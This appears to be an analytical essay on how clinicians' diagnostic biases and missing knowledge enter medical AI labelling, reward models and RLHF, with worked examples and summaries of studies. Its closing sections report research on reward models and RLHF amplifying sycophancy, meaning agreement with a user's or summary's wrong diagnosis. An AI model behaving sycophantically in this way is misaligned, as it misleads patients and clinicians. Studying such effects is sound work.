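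Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether experts can recognise bias. They asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of a doctor working through a case and mark which biases were present. They recruited the physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so the participants should have been good at this. The cases were ambiguous, and half had endings that implied the doctor's diagnosis was right, while the rest implied it was wrong.

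The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis turned out right and 3.45 when it turned out wrong. They agreed on which biases were present barely more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.000 to 0.044 for individual biases). Clearer examples might have produced more agreement, but real diagnostic errors are often ambiguous too.

This undermines most attempts to name the bias behind a past error, including the claim that anchoring explained the error in the case of the woman with tuberculosis. It does not affect the experiments or Ly's analyses of hospital records, because they compare what physicians did under different conditions without judging what the physicians were thinking.

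### Teaching clinicians to recognise bias

If faulty habits cause the errors, clinicians who learn to spot those habits should make fewer errors. Few studies have tested this. The review *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* found 13 studies of teaching about bias. Only five concerned cognitive bias, and only one of the 13 was a randomised trial.

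Direct tests of efforts to counter bias have mostly found no clear benefit. In two studies, medical students on an emergency medicine rotation learned about biases and then diagnosed written cases, and they made no fewer errors. A workshop for family medicine residents did not raise supervisors' ratings of the residents' diagnostic accuracy. Another study compared two checklists. The one that prompted doctors to check their own thinking for flaws had no significant benefit, while the one that listed 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy.

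Ginsburg nevertheless considers the research mixed but says it tends to show a benefit "over a variety of outcome measures". The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. Courses teach doctors to define biases and name them in a case, but Zwaan and colleagues found that even specialists in diagnostic error cannot name them consistently.

Some evidence suggests that teaching students about biases improves their diagnoses. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a quasi-experiment by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned about biases did significantly better than a control group on five test cases. However, the researchers did not assign students to the groups at random, and the cases had common biases built into them, which favored the students who had taken the course.

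Defenders of bias training can reply that most courses are too general. Martínez and Martínez argue that each bias needs its own remedy. They suggest countering anchoring by delaying the final decision or starting from several hypotheses, and countering confirmation bias by looking for evidence that the favoured diagnosis is wrong. If they are right, more specific training may work even though general courses have failed. But clinicians would then have to know which bias is affecting them, which is hard even in hindsight.

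The usual advice to slow down has also done poorly in experiments. In the experiment by Staal and colleagues, residents took 115 seconds on average to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach an incorrect one. People take longer over cases they find difficult, so this does not show that slow thinking does harm. Three trials provide better evidence. Researchers told some doctors or students to be thorough and others to go as fast as they could, and accuracy did not differ. In a further trial, however, severe time pressure increased errors among novices. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2025) conclude that research does not support teaching emergency residents to correct their biases with analytical thinking.

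### Knowledge that separates look-alike diseases

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tried teaching doctors about diseases instead, in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*. They recruited 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. Each resident spent up to two hours on written cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For every case, the residents listed findings for and against several diagnoses, picked out the findings that distinguish one disease from another, and compared their lists with those of experts.

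A week later, the residents judged the diagnosis in one case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, along with unrelated cases. They then diagnosed six new cases in what the researchers presented as a separate study. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all six had other causes.

On cases resembling the disease they had just seen, residents who had trained on that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, while those who had trained on the other group scored 0.24 (difference 0.16, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). Everyone had practised the same method of comparing diagnoses, so this suggests that the higher score came from knowledge of particular diseases rather than a better general habit of reasoning.

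It is less clear that the training protected residents against bias in particular. The paper calls the lower-scoring group "non-immunised". But on the three cases that did not resemble the disease they had just seen, this was the group with the relevant training, and the "immunised" group had none. Sorting the four averages by whether residents had trained on the diseases being tested gives a different picture:

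| Average score out of 1 | No similar case beforehand | Similar case beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on these diseases | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Not trained on these diseases | 0.36 | 0.24 |

A similar case lowered the score by 0.12 without training and by only 0.01 with it, as would be expected if training protected against bias. The 0.11 gap between those losses equals the difference between the paper's two groups over both kinds of case, (0.40 + 0.36) − (0.24 + 0.41), which was not significant (p = 0.17). Training did significantly improve diagnosis of the diseases it covered (p = 0.02), but the trial does not establish whether it helped more when a recent case was misleading the residents.

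Another experiment from 2020, with 62 residents in Rotterdam, tested this more directly by measuring knowledge instead of teaching it. After a similar sequence of biasing and test cases, the residents saw the name of each disease followed by 24 findings, and had at most two seconds per finding to decide whether it belonged to the disease. The researchers scored the residents' answers on the findings that distinguish the disease from similar diseases, and split the residents into a more knowledgeable half and a less knowledgeable half.

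On four cases that resembled ones they had just seen, the less knowledgeable half of the residents gave the earlier diagnosis an average of 0.97 times, compared with 0.35 times for the more knowledgeable half (p = 0.001). The two halves did not differ significantly when they had not seen a similar case beforehand. Here the effect of a recent case did depend on knowledge (p = 0.03).

Time did not explain the difference. Both halves took about equally long, and both spent longer on a case when they had just seen a similar one. The extra thought seems to have helped only residents who knew what to look for. This fits the later finding that better-informed residents resisted a misleading early detail without taking more time.

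The Rotterdam result has two weaknesses. Residents were not randomly assigned to know more or less, so the better-informed ones may have differed in other ways. The less knowledgeable half made more of these errors after a similar case than without one, but the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

In most cases, bias and missing knowledge probably cause errors together. A recent patient brings the wrong disease to mind, and the clinician rejects it only if they know the finding that rules it out. Mamede and colleagues write that their results do not refute the influence of bias, but suggest that specific knowledge counteracts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, concludes that biases and knowledge gaps contribute comparably to diagnostic failure. That is hard to establish, because the experiments are designed to provoke bias and reviews of past errors cannot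 reliably separate the causes.

### Choosing and preparing reviewers

None of these experiments involved clinicians labelling a model's answers, but the dispute matters to developers who hire them for that work. If reasoning habits cause most errors, a developer could give every reviewer the same short course on bias and assign cases freely, but if missing knowledge matters more, the developer has to match reviewers to diseases. A cardiologist who reliably labels answers about chest pain could still easily be misled by a question about chronic diarrhoea.

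The evidence favours matching. Courses on bias are cheap but have rarely improved diagnosis, whereas two hours of comparing similar diseases improved it a week later. But this training covers only one group of diseases at a time, so a reviewer who labels cases from 20 groups would need about 40 hours. Mamede and colleagues also expect doctors to need repeated sessions for the effect to last.

Testing what reviewers already know would take less of their time. At two seconds per finding, the quiz used in Rotterdam takes under a minute for each disease, but experts have to write it first. A developer could use the results to decide who labels which cases. Seniority is a poor substitute for this test. In the 2010 experiment, the more experienced residents were the ones who showed the bias, and Mamede and colleagues say it is unknown whether experience by itself makes doctors more or less susceptible.

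Telling reviewers to distrust their first impressions could also do harm. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) argue in *Clarifying the muddle* that the shortcuts behind many biases are reliable in the right setting. For example, a doctor who sees the typical ECG pattern of a heart attack is right to send the patient straight to coronary care. A reviewer who second-guessed every such case would work more slowly and might reject some good answers.

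Reviewers can share gaps in knowledge as well as habits of reasoning. Suppose four of five reviewers do not know the finding that distinguishes coeliac disease from inflammatory bowel disease, and a recent case leads them to choose the wrong one. A majority vote would then discard the label from the only reviewer who knew the finding.

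## How labelling tasks let these errors in

Even a reviewer who knows the disease well works on a task designed by the developer, who chooses what the reviewer reads first, what form the judgment takes and, often, how much time the reviewer has.

A hypothetical lung specialist spends an afternoon labelling. One case is summarised as a "probable flare-up" in a 68-year-old man with known heart failure who has been breathless for two days. Below the summary are two model answers. Answer A is long, agrees at the start that heart failure is the likely cause, and then discusses his diuretic. Answer B is shorter and says a doctor should rule out a blood clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism) today. B is better, because the man does have a clot. The specialist has to pick the better answer and write criteria for scoring other answers to the same question before opening the next case. There are five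 points at which the specialist could go wrong.

| Point in the task | Error that could enter | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The case summary already names a diagnosis | Anchoring, confirmation bias | Hospital records and clinical experiments |
| The reviewer reads a model's answer before forming a view | Automation bias | Clinical trials and a few small labelling experiments |
| The reviewer skims a long answer once its opening looks right | Premature closure | Clinical experiments, with indirect support from one labelling experiment |
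| The reviewer writes criteria from remembered patients | Availability bias | Hospital records and clinical experiments |
| Pay and quotas reward speed | Any of these | Former annotators' testimony and timings from one labelling experiment |

### A summary that names the diagnosis

A specialist who reads "probable flare-up" in the summary is in much the same position as the emergency physicians who tested for embolism about a third less often when the triage note mentioned heart failure. Reviewers judge answers rather than order tests, but a reviewer influenced by the summary in the same way would give answer B too little credit for recommending a test.

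The suggestion in a summary can also come from a machine. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) examined whether physicians notice when a machine has classified patients wrongly. For two experiments, they used a survey platform to recruit 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

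The classification was meaningless. In one experiment the drug helped both groups equally (70% recovered with it and 20% without it), and in the other it had no effect (70% recovered with or without it). At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that works (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
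| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians had the evidence to reject the classification, but on average they followed it. One possible reason is that when the drug worked, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and had only about three untreated patients for comparison. This cannot be the whole explanation, because when the drug was useless, they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, most of whom recovered anyway, and still rated the drug at 47. Their nearly correct rating of 51 for the working drug may therefore have been luck.

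Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. Our specialist, by contrast, knows a great deal about breathlessness. But the physicians in these experiments saw the outcome of every decision, while reviewers seldom learn what happened to the patient and so have less chance of discovering that a summary misled them. The pattern may not depend much on AI, because an earlier version of the experiment with members of the public produced the same pattern without emphasising AI.

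### A model's answer read first

The specialist now reads answer A without first settling on a diagnosis. This allows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this bias. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

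| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in correct diagnoses is an average that includes the three cases with sound advice. If both groups performed equally well on those cases, the gap on the three cases with erroneous advice was about 29 points.

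Some of that gap may come from help that the other group received, rather than harm from the errors. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it does not show how these physicians would have done alone. Every physician in the trial had AI training, so it also cannot show whether the training helped, although Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that it made no difference to the bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a more specific remedy, with 72 physicians.

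Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Wrong advice with a convincing explanation lowered the public's accuracy by about 21%, while the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgment, especially if it came with an explanation.

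Reviewers who compare model answers usually read them before recording their own view, which is the less favourable order. A developer could instead ask for the reviewer's diagnosis first. These experiments do not show whether an answer also gains from appearing before a competing one, because they varied when the advice came, not the order of the answers.

The summary and the answer may also reinforce each other. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a paper in JAMA Internal Medicine which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. Whether they do depends on how often both are wrong on the same cases. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 20 cases in 100, and the specialist working alone would also misdiagnose 20. If their errors are independent, the specialist would miss about 4 of the model's 20 errors. But both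 have read the same summary, and if "probable flare-up" misleads them in the same cases, the specialist could miss all 20.

### Checking labels that a model has suggested

Some tasks go further than showing the reviewer a model's answer and ask the reviewer to approve a label that a model has already filled in. There is evidence about this practice from labelling itself.

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal and colleagues had 18 people mark the medical terms in hospital notes and match each to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. The researchers call them clinicians, but 14 were still medical students. In one part of the study, most annotators received notes with about three-quarters of the terms already marked and matched. The researchers had deliberately made 15% of those matches wrong.

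The annotators caught most of the mistakes. The median annotator accepted 17% of the wrong suggested matches unchanged, but one accepted only 8% and another 58%. Those who accepted more had done no worse at the task before they saw suggestions, so a test of skill would not have identified them. Flagging the less certain suggestions made no noticeable difference.

Most of the mistakes that annotators let through were isolated, and a majority vote would have removed them, but a few were shared. For a patient with a persistent cough, the system suggested "persistence", a concept that means mental perseverance, and 10 annotators accepted it. At most 15 annotators were receiving suggestions, so a majority vote would have kept the mistake. None of the 10 opened the correct definition, which was one click away.

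A suggestion still influences labellers who record their own judgment first. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian school students with no medical training looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. They recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. They changed 243 of their 2,550 diagnoses, or about 10%.

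Whether those changes were improvements depends on which labels are treated as correct. Judged by the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays, 184 changes were right and 59 were wrong. But a panel of one radiologist and two trainees considered 23 of the 50 images too borderline to call. The students changed 12% of their answers on those images, compared with 7% on the others, and 116 of their 142 changes on the borderline images moved towards the collection's label. The researchers had trained the AI on labels from the same collection. On images the panel could not call, the AI therefore mostly moved the students' answers towards the labels it was trained on, and these changes counted as greater accuracy when scored against the collection's labels.

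On the 27 clearer images, 61 changes were right and 40 were wrong according to the panel's labels, a much smaller benefit. The panel is also an imperfect standard, because its members often disagreed about the exact grade (kappa 0.18). School students are a poor stand-in for radiologists, so the experiment is better evidence about answer keys than about how easily a clinician changes a label.

For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 specialist radiologists reviewed X-rays alongside labels that a language model had extracted from the original reports. They chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree", and were instructed to choose "Agree Mostly" if the labels were plausible. Three radiologists reviewed each X-ray independently, but all three started from the same suggested labels, so their agreement does not show which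 labels they would have chosen unprompted.

A developer could test how suggestions affect reviewers by giving some reviewers none. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) describes a design in which two of five expert annotators never received suggestions.

The same problem can affect written answers. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch or starting from a model's draft. The drafts were generally accurate, but the doctors showed some automation bias, a tendency to accept the model's errors. When the doctors told the model what to change instead of editing the text themselves, they saved effort but introduced errors.

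Suggestions from a model can also reduce errors, so developers need not avoid them. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians read scan reports and classified deposits in the neck arteries by type, a task close to labelling. They made their most common mistake, placing the most complicated type one category too low, 88 times without help and 21 times with help from the model DeepSeek-R1. This looks like a shared error, which more votes from junior physicians might not have removed.

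The model's suggestions also turned 33 of the physicians' 800 readings (4.1%) from right to wrong. In 12 of the 33, the physicians made the opposite mistake, placing a deposit one category too high. Suggestions from a single model can therefore correct one shared error while introducing another, and the developer needs an independent answer key to tell which effect is larger.

### A long answer that opens well

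Answer A opens with the diagnosis the specialist expects and then continues for several hundred words. The specialist may check the opening and skim the rest. In the diagnostic experiments, students read faster after an early misleading detail, but residents slowed down. Both groups were reading patients' cases, and a specialist may read a model's answer differently.

A September 2026 study tested a task closer to the reviewer's. Ashoo reports that junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected only 15.8% of the fabrications in medical information from GPT-4o, and that 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when more was at stake for the patient. These figures do not show why the clinicians missed so many. Some may have skimmed, while others may have read every word without knowing that a statement was false.

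The worst fault in answer A is that it never mentions an embolism. The experiment by Levy and colleagues suggests that people who check a machine's work are bad at noticing omissions. Annotators who worked from pre-marked notes had to correct the system's suggestions and find the terms it had not marked. They found a median of 58% of those unmarked terms, while annotators who started from blank notes found 74%. For example, everyone who started from blank notes marked "RV thrombus", a clot in the right side of the heart, but only 46% of those with pre-marked notes did.

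Only three people worked without suggestions, so that comparison is weak. It is better to compare each annotator with their own earlier work. In the previous part of the study, nobody had pre-marked notes. Between that part and this one, the proportion of such terms found fell by an average of 12% among annotators who received suggestions and rose by 4% among the rest. The annotators did not notice the drop, and in the exit survey all of them said the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to find.

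Marking terms is a much narrower task than judging medical advice, but both carry the same risk. A specialist who confirms each statement in answer A may never ask what a good answer would have added. Answer B should help because it explicitly mentions the embolism, but a reviewer who scores one answer at a time doesn't have that reminder.

### Criteria written from remembered patients

When specialists write the criteria for grading an answer, they tend to think of similar patients, and recent or alarming ones come to mind most easily. For a question about breathlessness, a specialist who diagnosed a pulmonary embolism last week may award 8 points for mentioning embolism. Another, whose last breathless patient had pneumonia, may ask for a chest X-ray and leave embolism out.

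The evidence for this step comes from clinical research on the effects of recent patients and recent reading. None of that research involved writing rubric criteria, a task that allows more time for thought than a first-impression diagnosis. A memory can also improve a rubric if it reminds the specialist of a danger that other physicians overlook.

An omission is harder to detect in a rubric than in a set of preference labels. When three reviewers choose between A and B, any disagreement shows up in the data. If one reviewer writes the criteria and forgets embolism, the data show no gap, and no answer is penalised for omitting it. A second reviewer might add the missing item, but could easily check only what is already there, as the annotators with pre-marked notes did. A physician revising criteria drafted by a language model could do the same. If the physician also knows how the case ended,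 the missing criterion may seem obvious in hindsight, though it would not have been at the time.

### Quotas, pay and house rules

A specialist labelling one case may have others to label that afternoon, but it is difficult to establish from outside how hard reviewers have to work. Former workers' accounts are therefore useful, even though nobody has verified them. Yicai's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026), roughly "The doctors who train large models can't go on", interviews three former workers under pseudonyms. All three had left their jobs, so they may be unhappier than most reviewers.

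Zhong Sheng spent three years at a medical software company, extracting diagnoses, drugs and other details from hospital records to train a model. He had a medical college education but no physician's licence, so his job differed from that of a clinician who judges model answers. He says his daily target rose in steps from 150 patients to 280. By the time he left, even 300 a day did not earn full performance pay, and his wages had fallen by more than half.

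By his account, a new patient's record needed 10 to 20 labels and took two or three minutes, while the longest records needed more than 60 labels and could take over 20 minutes. Labelling 300 of the simplest records would therefore take 10 to 15 hours. The physicians who labelled for Lyu and colleagues would need about 27 hours for 300 examples at their pace.

Such targets plausibly lower accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. In the study by Levy and colleagues, faster annotators tended to make more errors, and some accepted suggestions in under a second. One of the most careful annotators took almost twice the median time. But fast annotators may differ from slow ones in other ways, and in the diagnostic trials only severe time pressure harmed performance, and only among novices. Zhong's description sounds closer to severe pressure than to a request to be quick.

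Rules about which answers are acceptable could do more damage than working quickly, because they apply to every reviewer. Zhou Yan spent two months scoring conversations between users and a large internet company's health assistant. Two people scored each conversation and then had to agree on a result, which a team leader checked. Zhou describes an unwritten rule against giving full marks too readily. The leader sent back work with too many full marks, so reviewers looked for faults in good answers.

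Reviewers who each find a different fault add mostly random error to the scores. But if they all settle on the same convenient complaint, such as a missing warning, training on their scores could teach a model to add unnecessary warnings.

Lin Jing, a dermatologist with more than 20 years' experience, worked part-time diagnosing patients from single photographs, with no other information about them. She says the doctors used different names for diseases and different levels of detail, then spent hours reconciling their answers. The company did not pay for that time, so two or three hours of work could earn one hour's pay.

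When the project resumed under a new manager, the training included an instruction not to give very rare diagnoses. Lin thought this was wrong because, with only a photograph to go on, she would normally list every reasonable possibility, including rare diseases. She turned the job down. She suspects the company wanted to avoid disputes and repeated work.

An instruction like this produces shared errors even if no reviewer reasons badly. Suppose five dermatologists look at a photograph of a rare skin cancer that resembles eczema, and two of them recognise it. Because of the instruction, all five write "eczema", and the company records perfect agreement. Without it, the two might have disagreed with the others, prompting a discussion or a request for a biopsy result.

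## What preference labels record and what a reward model learns from them

If the lung specialist picks answer B over answer A because B mentions a blood clot, and a colleague picks B because it is shorter, their preference labels are identical. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) also points out this limitation. Researchers can work out what the choices reflect only if reviewers also assess each answer separately.

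### The MOOVE audit

Clinicians on the MOOVE platform choose between model responses and also score them. A negative score means a clinically meaningful fault. Elhassan and colleagues had full ratings for 5,168 of the 26,804 choices, which covered 13 models, so they could check each of those 5,168 choices against the same clinician's scores.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
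|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Depending on the criterion, clinicians chose the answer they had scored lower in only 2.1% to 4.0% of votes, but the chosen answer scored no higher than the other in 39.0% to 46.0%. In 19.8% of votes, it scored no higher on any criterion.

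Elhassan and colleagues then tested how well different features of the answers predicted the choice. They used a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features don't help and approaches 1 when they predict every choice almost perfectly. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, reached 0.588. Refusing to help and urging the user to seek further care had almost no predictive value (0.0002). They conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety.

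As a remedy, it proposes a safety-adjusted ranking of the models. If a clinician chose A but scored B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the adjusted ranking counts that vote for B. This raises several of the more cautious models and lowers some persuasive but clinically weaker ones. But the adjustment could reverse at most 6.1% of votes in the fully rated comparisons (4.0% plus 2.1%), and it doesn't change any ties, although most of the paper's argument is based on them.

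### Ties, clarity and unequal tasks

The same figures allow a more favorable reading of the clinicians' choices. When clinicians scored the two answers differently for accuracy, they chose the higher-scoring one 97% of the time. For harmlessness, the figure was 93%. Most of the remaining votes were ties, which are not necessarily a problem, because it makes sense to choose the clearer answer when both are safe and correct. The audit does not report how many ties were between two good answers and how many were between two dangerous ones.

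Clarity and completeness can also be part of clinical quality. A clinician who noticed that answer A omits an embolism would presumably mark it down for completeness, which the audit counts as a surface feature. The surface features and safety scores also overlap heavily. Together they reach 0.731, with the surface features adding 0.18 to what the safety scores explain alone, and the safety scores adding 0.14 in the reverse case. The difference between those gains is weak evidence that presentation outweighs safety.

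Comparisons between models are weaker still, because the models answered different questions. Clinicians gave electrocardiograms only to models that can read images, and 89.9% of the answers to those questions had a clinically meaningful fault. The model clinicians preferred most, gpt-oss-120b, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but some of that gap may come from the questions. One of the paper's charts shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but across the 12 models in the paper's main results table the correlation is about −0.06, or practically none.

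The same person chose between the answers and scored them, and a clinician who likes an answer overall may score it generously on everything. Scores from a different person might contradict the choices more often.

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that style mattered less. On the study's platform, 357 clinicians asked their own questions and judged 1,571 pairs of answers. They could also declare a tie or reject both answers. Half of the judgments took less than 55 seconds. Winning answers were longer (a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804), but length had no clear effect once the researchers adjusted for other features. Bold text helped an answer win, but adjusting for style barely changed the models' ratings (correlation 0.96).

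This result is more reassuring about model rankings, which average over many votes, than about the individual choices that train a reward model. Style could sway many of those choices without changing a model's rank much. Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

Neither study measured anchoring, premature closure or any other named reasoning error, and the MOOVE audit would miss a typical case. A clinician who has anchored on heart failure will choose answer A and probably score it as more accurate. The audit then finds no contradiction between the choice and the scores, so the adjusted ranking keeps the vote. To detect the error, a researcher would need evidence independent of the reviewer's judgment, such as the scan that showed the clot.

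### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into rewards, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a reward, r, and assumes that the gap between two rewards determines how often reviewers choose one answer over the other:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the votes. An answer whose reward is 1 higher than the other's wins 73% of the votes, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88%.

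During training, the reward model processes the question with each answer and produces two rewards. The formula converts them into a probability that the reviewer would make the choice in the dataset, and the training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is small if the chosen answer received a much higher reward and large if the other answer did. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty over all the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward.

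*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews earlier statistical work which found that the fitted rewards approach the true ones as labels accumulate, if reviewers choose in the way the formula assumes. Real choices can break the assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can reproduce. It adds that choices between two answers cannot show whether the reviewers belong to groups with different preferences. A developer might therefore be unable to tell from the labels alone that some reviewers had anchored and others had not.

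The "true" rewards here are those that best describe reviewers' choices, and the formula has no term for what was wrong with the patient.

### Random flips and a shared pull

An invented example shows how the two kinds of error affect the fitted rewards. Suppose answer B, which recommends ruling out a clot, should receive a reward 0.5 higher than answer A. Reviewers who make no further error would then choose B in 62% of votes.

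Suppose that slips of attention flip 20% of the votes at random. B still wins 57% of them (0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2). Suppose instead that the words "probable flare-up" make every reviewer favour A, the answer that accepts heart failure, as if its reward were 1.0 higher. B's reward is then effectively 0.5 below A's instead of 0.5 above it, and B's share of the votes falls to 38%.

| | No added error | 20% of votes flipped at random | Shared pull of 1.0 towards A |
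|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of votes for B | 62% | 57% | 38% |
| B's lead in the fitted rewards | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Likely range of B's share with 100 votes | 53–72% | 48–67% | 28–47% |
| Likely range with 10,000 votes | 61–63% | 56–58% | 37–39% |

Each range would contain B's share 95% of the time. With random flips, B might not come out ahead in 100 votes but is certain to in 10,000. The reward model then ranks the two answers correctly, although it underestimates B's lead. With the shared pull, the extra votes also remove the doubt, but they make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

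It is impossible to tell from the votes on a single pair which kind of error occurred. If the pull affects only one reviewer in five, B wins 57% of the votes, the same as with random flips. The difference appears across many pairs. Suppose a second patient's breathlessness really is a flare-up of heart failure, so the answer accepting that diagnosis should have the lead of 0.5. Random flips cut that answer's share to 57%, but a pull on every reviewer raises it to 82%. The pull favours the answer that accepts the summary's diagnosis for both patients, so a reward model trained on many such pairs can learn to reward accepting that diagnosis whether or not it is correct.

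Experiments suggest that reward models tolerate random error fairly well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the error-free labels. Learning followed the same trend as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that training on noisy labels takes more comparisons before the errors average out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 0.843 on a standard test without added noise, 0.804 when 25% of the labels were random, and 0.757 when half were.

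The same paper found that a systematic shift in the ratings hardly mattered, with scores between 0.808 and 0.846. This is consistent with the example because the shift applied to the whole rating scale. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains, adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change how the answers rank. An anchored reviewer gives a bonus only to answers that keep to the first diagnosis, which can change the ranking.

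### How training amplifies a small shared error

The developer next trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, and usually adds a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the training worked perfectly, it would change the odds of the model giving answer A instead of answer B as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ penalty weight)

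The penalty weight is usually well below 1, so dividing by it makes a small difference in reward much larger. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this formula to argue that stress among reviewers could affect a model. They offer no data for this hypothesis, but the arithmetic applies to any error that reviewers share.

In one example, reviewers would split evenly between two answers, but a shared error moves the vote to 53% for one of them. The fitted rewards then differ by 0.12. If the original model gave the two answers equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, the trained model would give the favoured answer 77% of the time, a 27-point shift from a 3-point shift in the labels. With a weight of 0.05, it would do so 92% of the time, a shift of 42 points.

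A small error does not always grow like this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which training increases sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. The same mathematics applies to other behaviour, including accepting a diagnosis from a case summary. Light training makes a behaviour more common if, among the original model's answers, those that show it receive a higher average reward than those that don't. The effect is largest when the original model gives both kinds of answer about equally often, and small when it almost never gives the anchored answer.

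How strongly reviewers favour one answer in each pair also matters. Suppose the anchored answer wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the danger is obvious. On the reward scale, the nine narrow wins add up to 3.6 and the one heavy loss contributes −4.6. The anchored answers would therefore have the lower average reward, even though they won most of the pairs. A few cases where nearly every reviewer recognises the danger could offset a mild shared error in many others, provided the reward model treats them as the same kind of case.

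Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest.

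*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured something close to anchoring in reward models. When a reward model had favoured the right answer and the user then suggested a different one, it switched in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The paper did not trace this switching to particular labels. Reward models can also differ from human reviewers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models favoured vague answers and jargon far more than people did.

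### A planted pull

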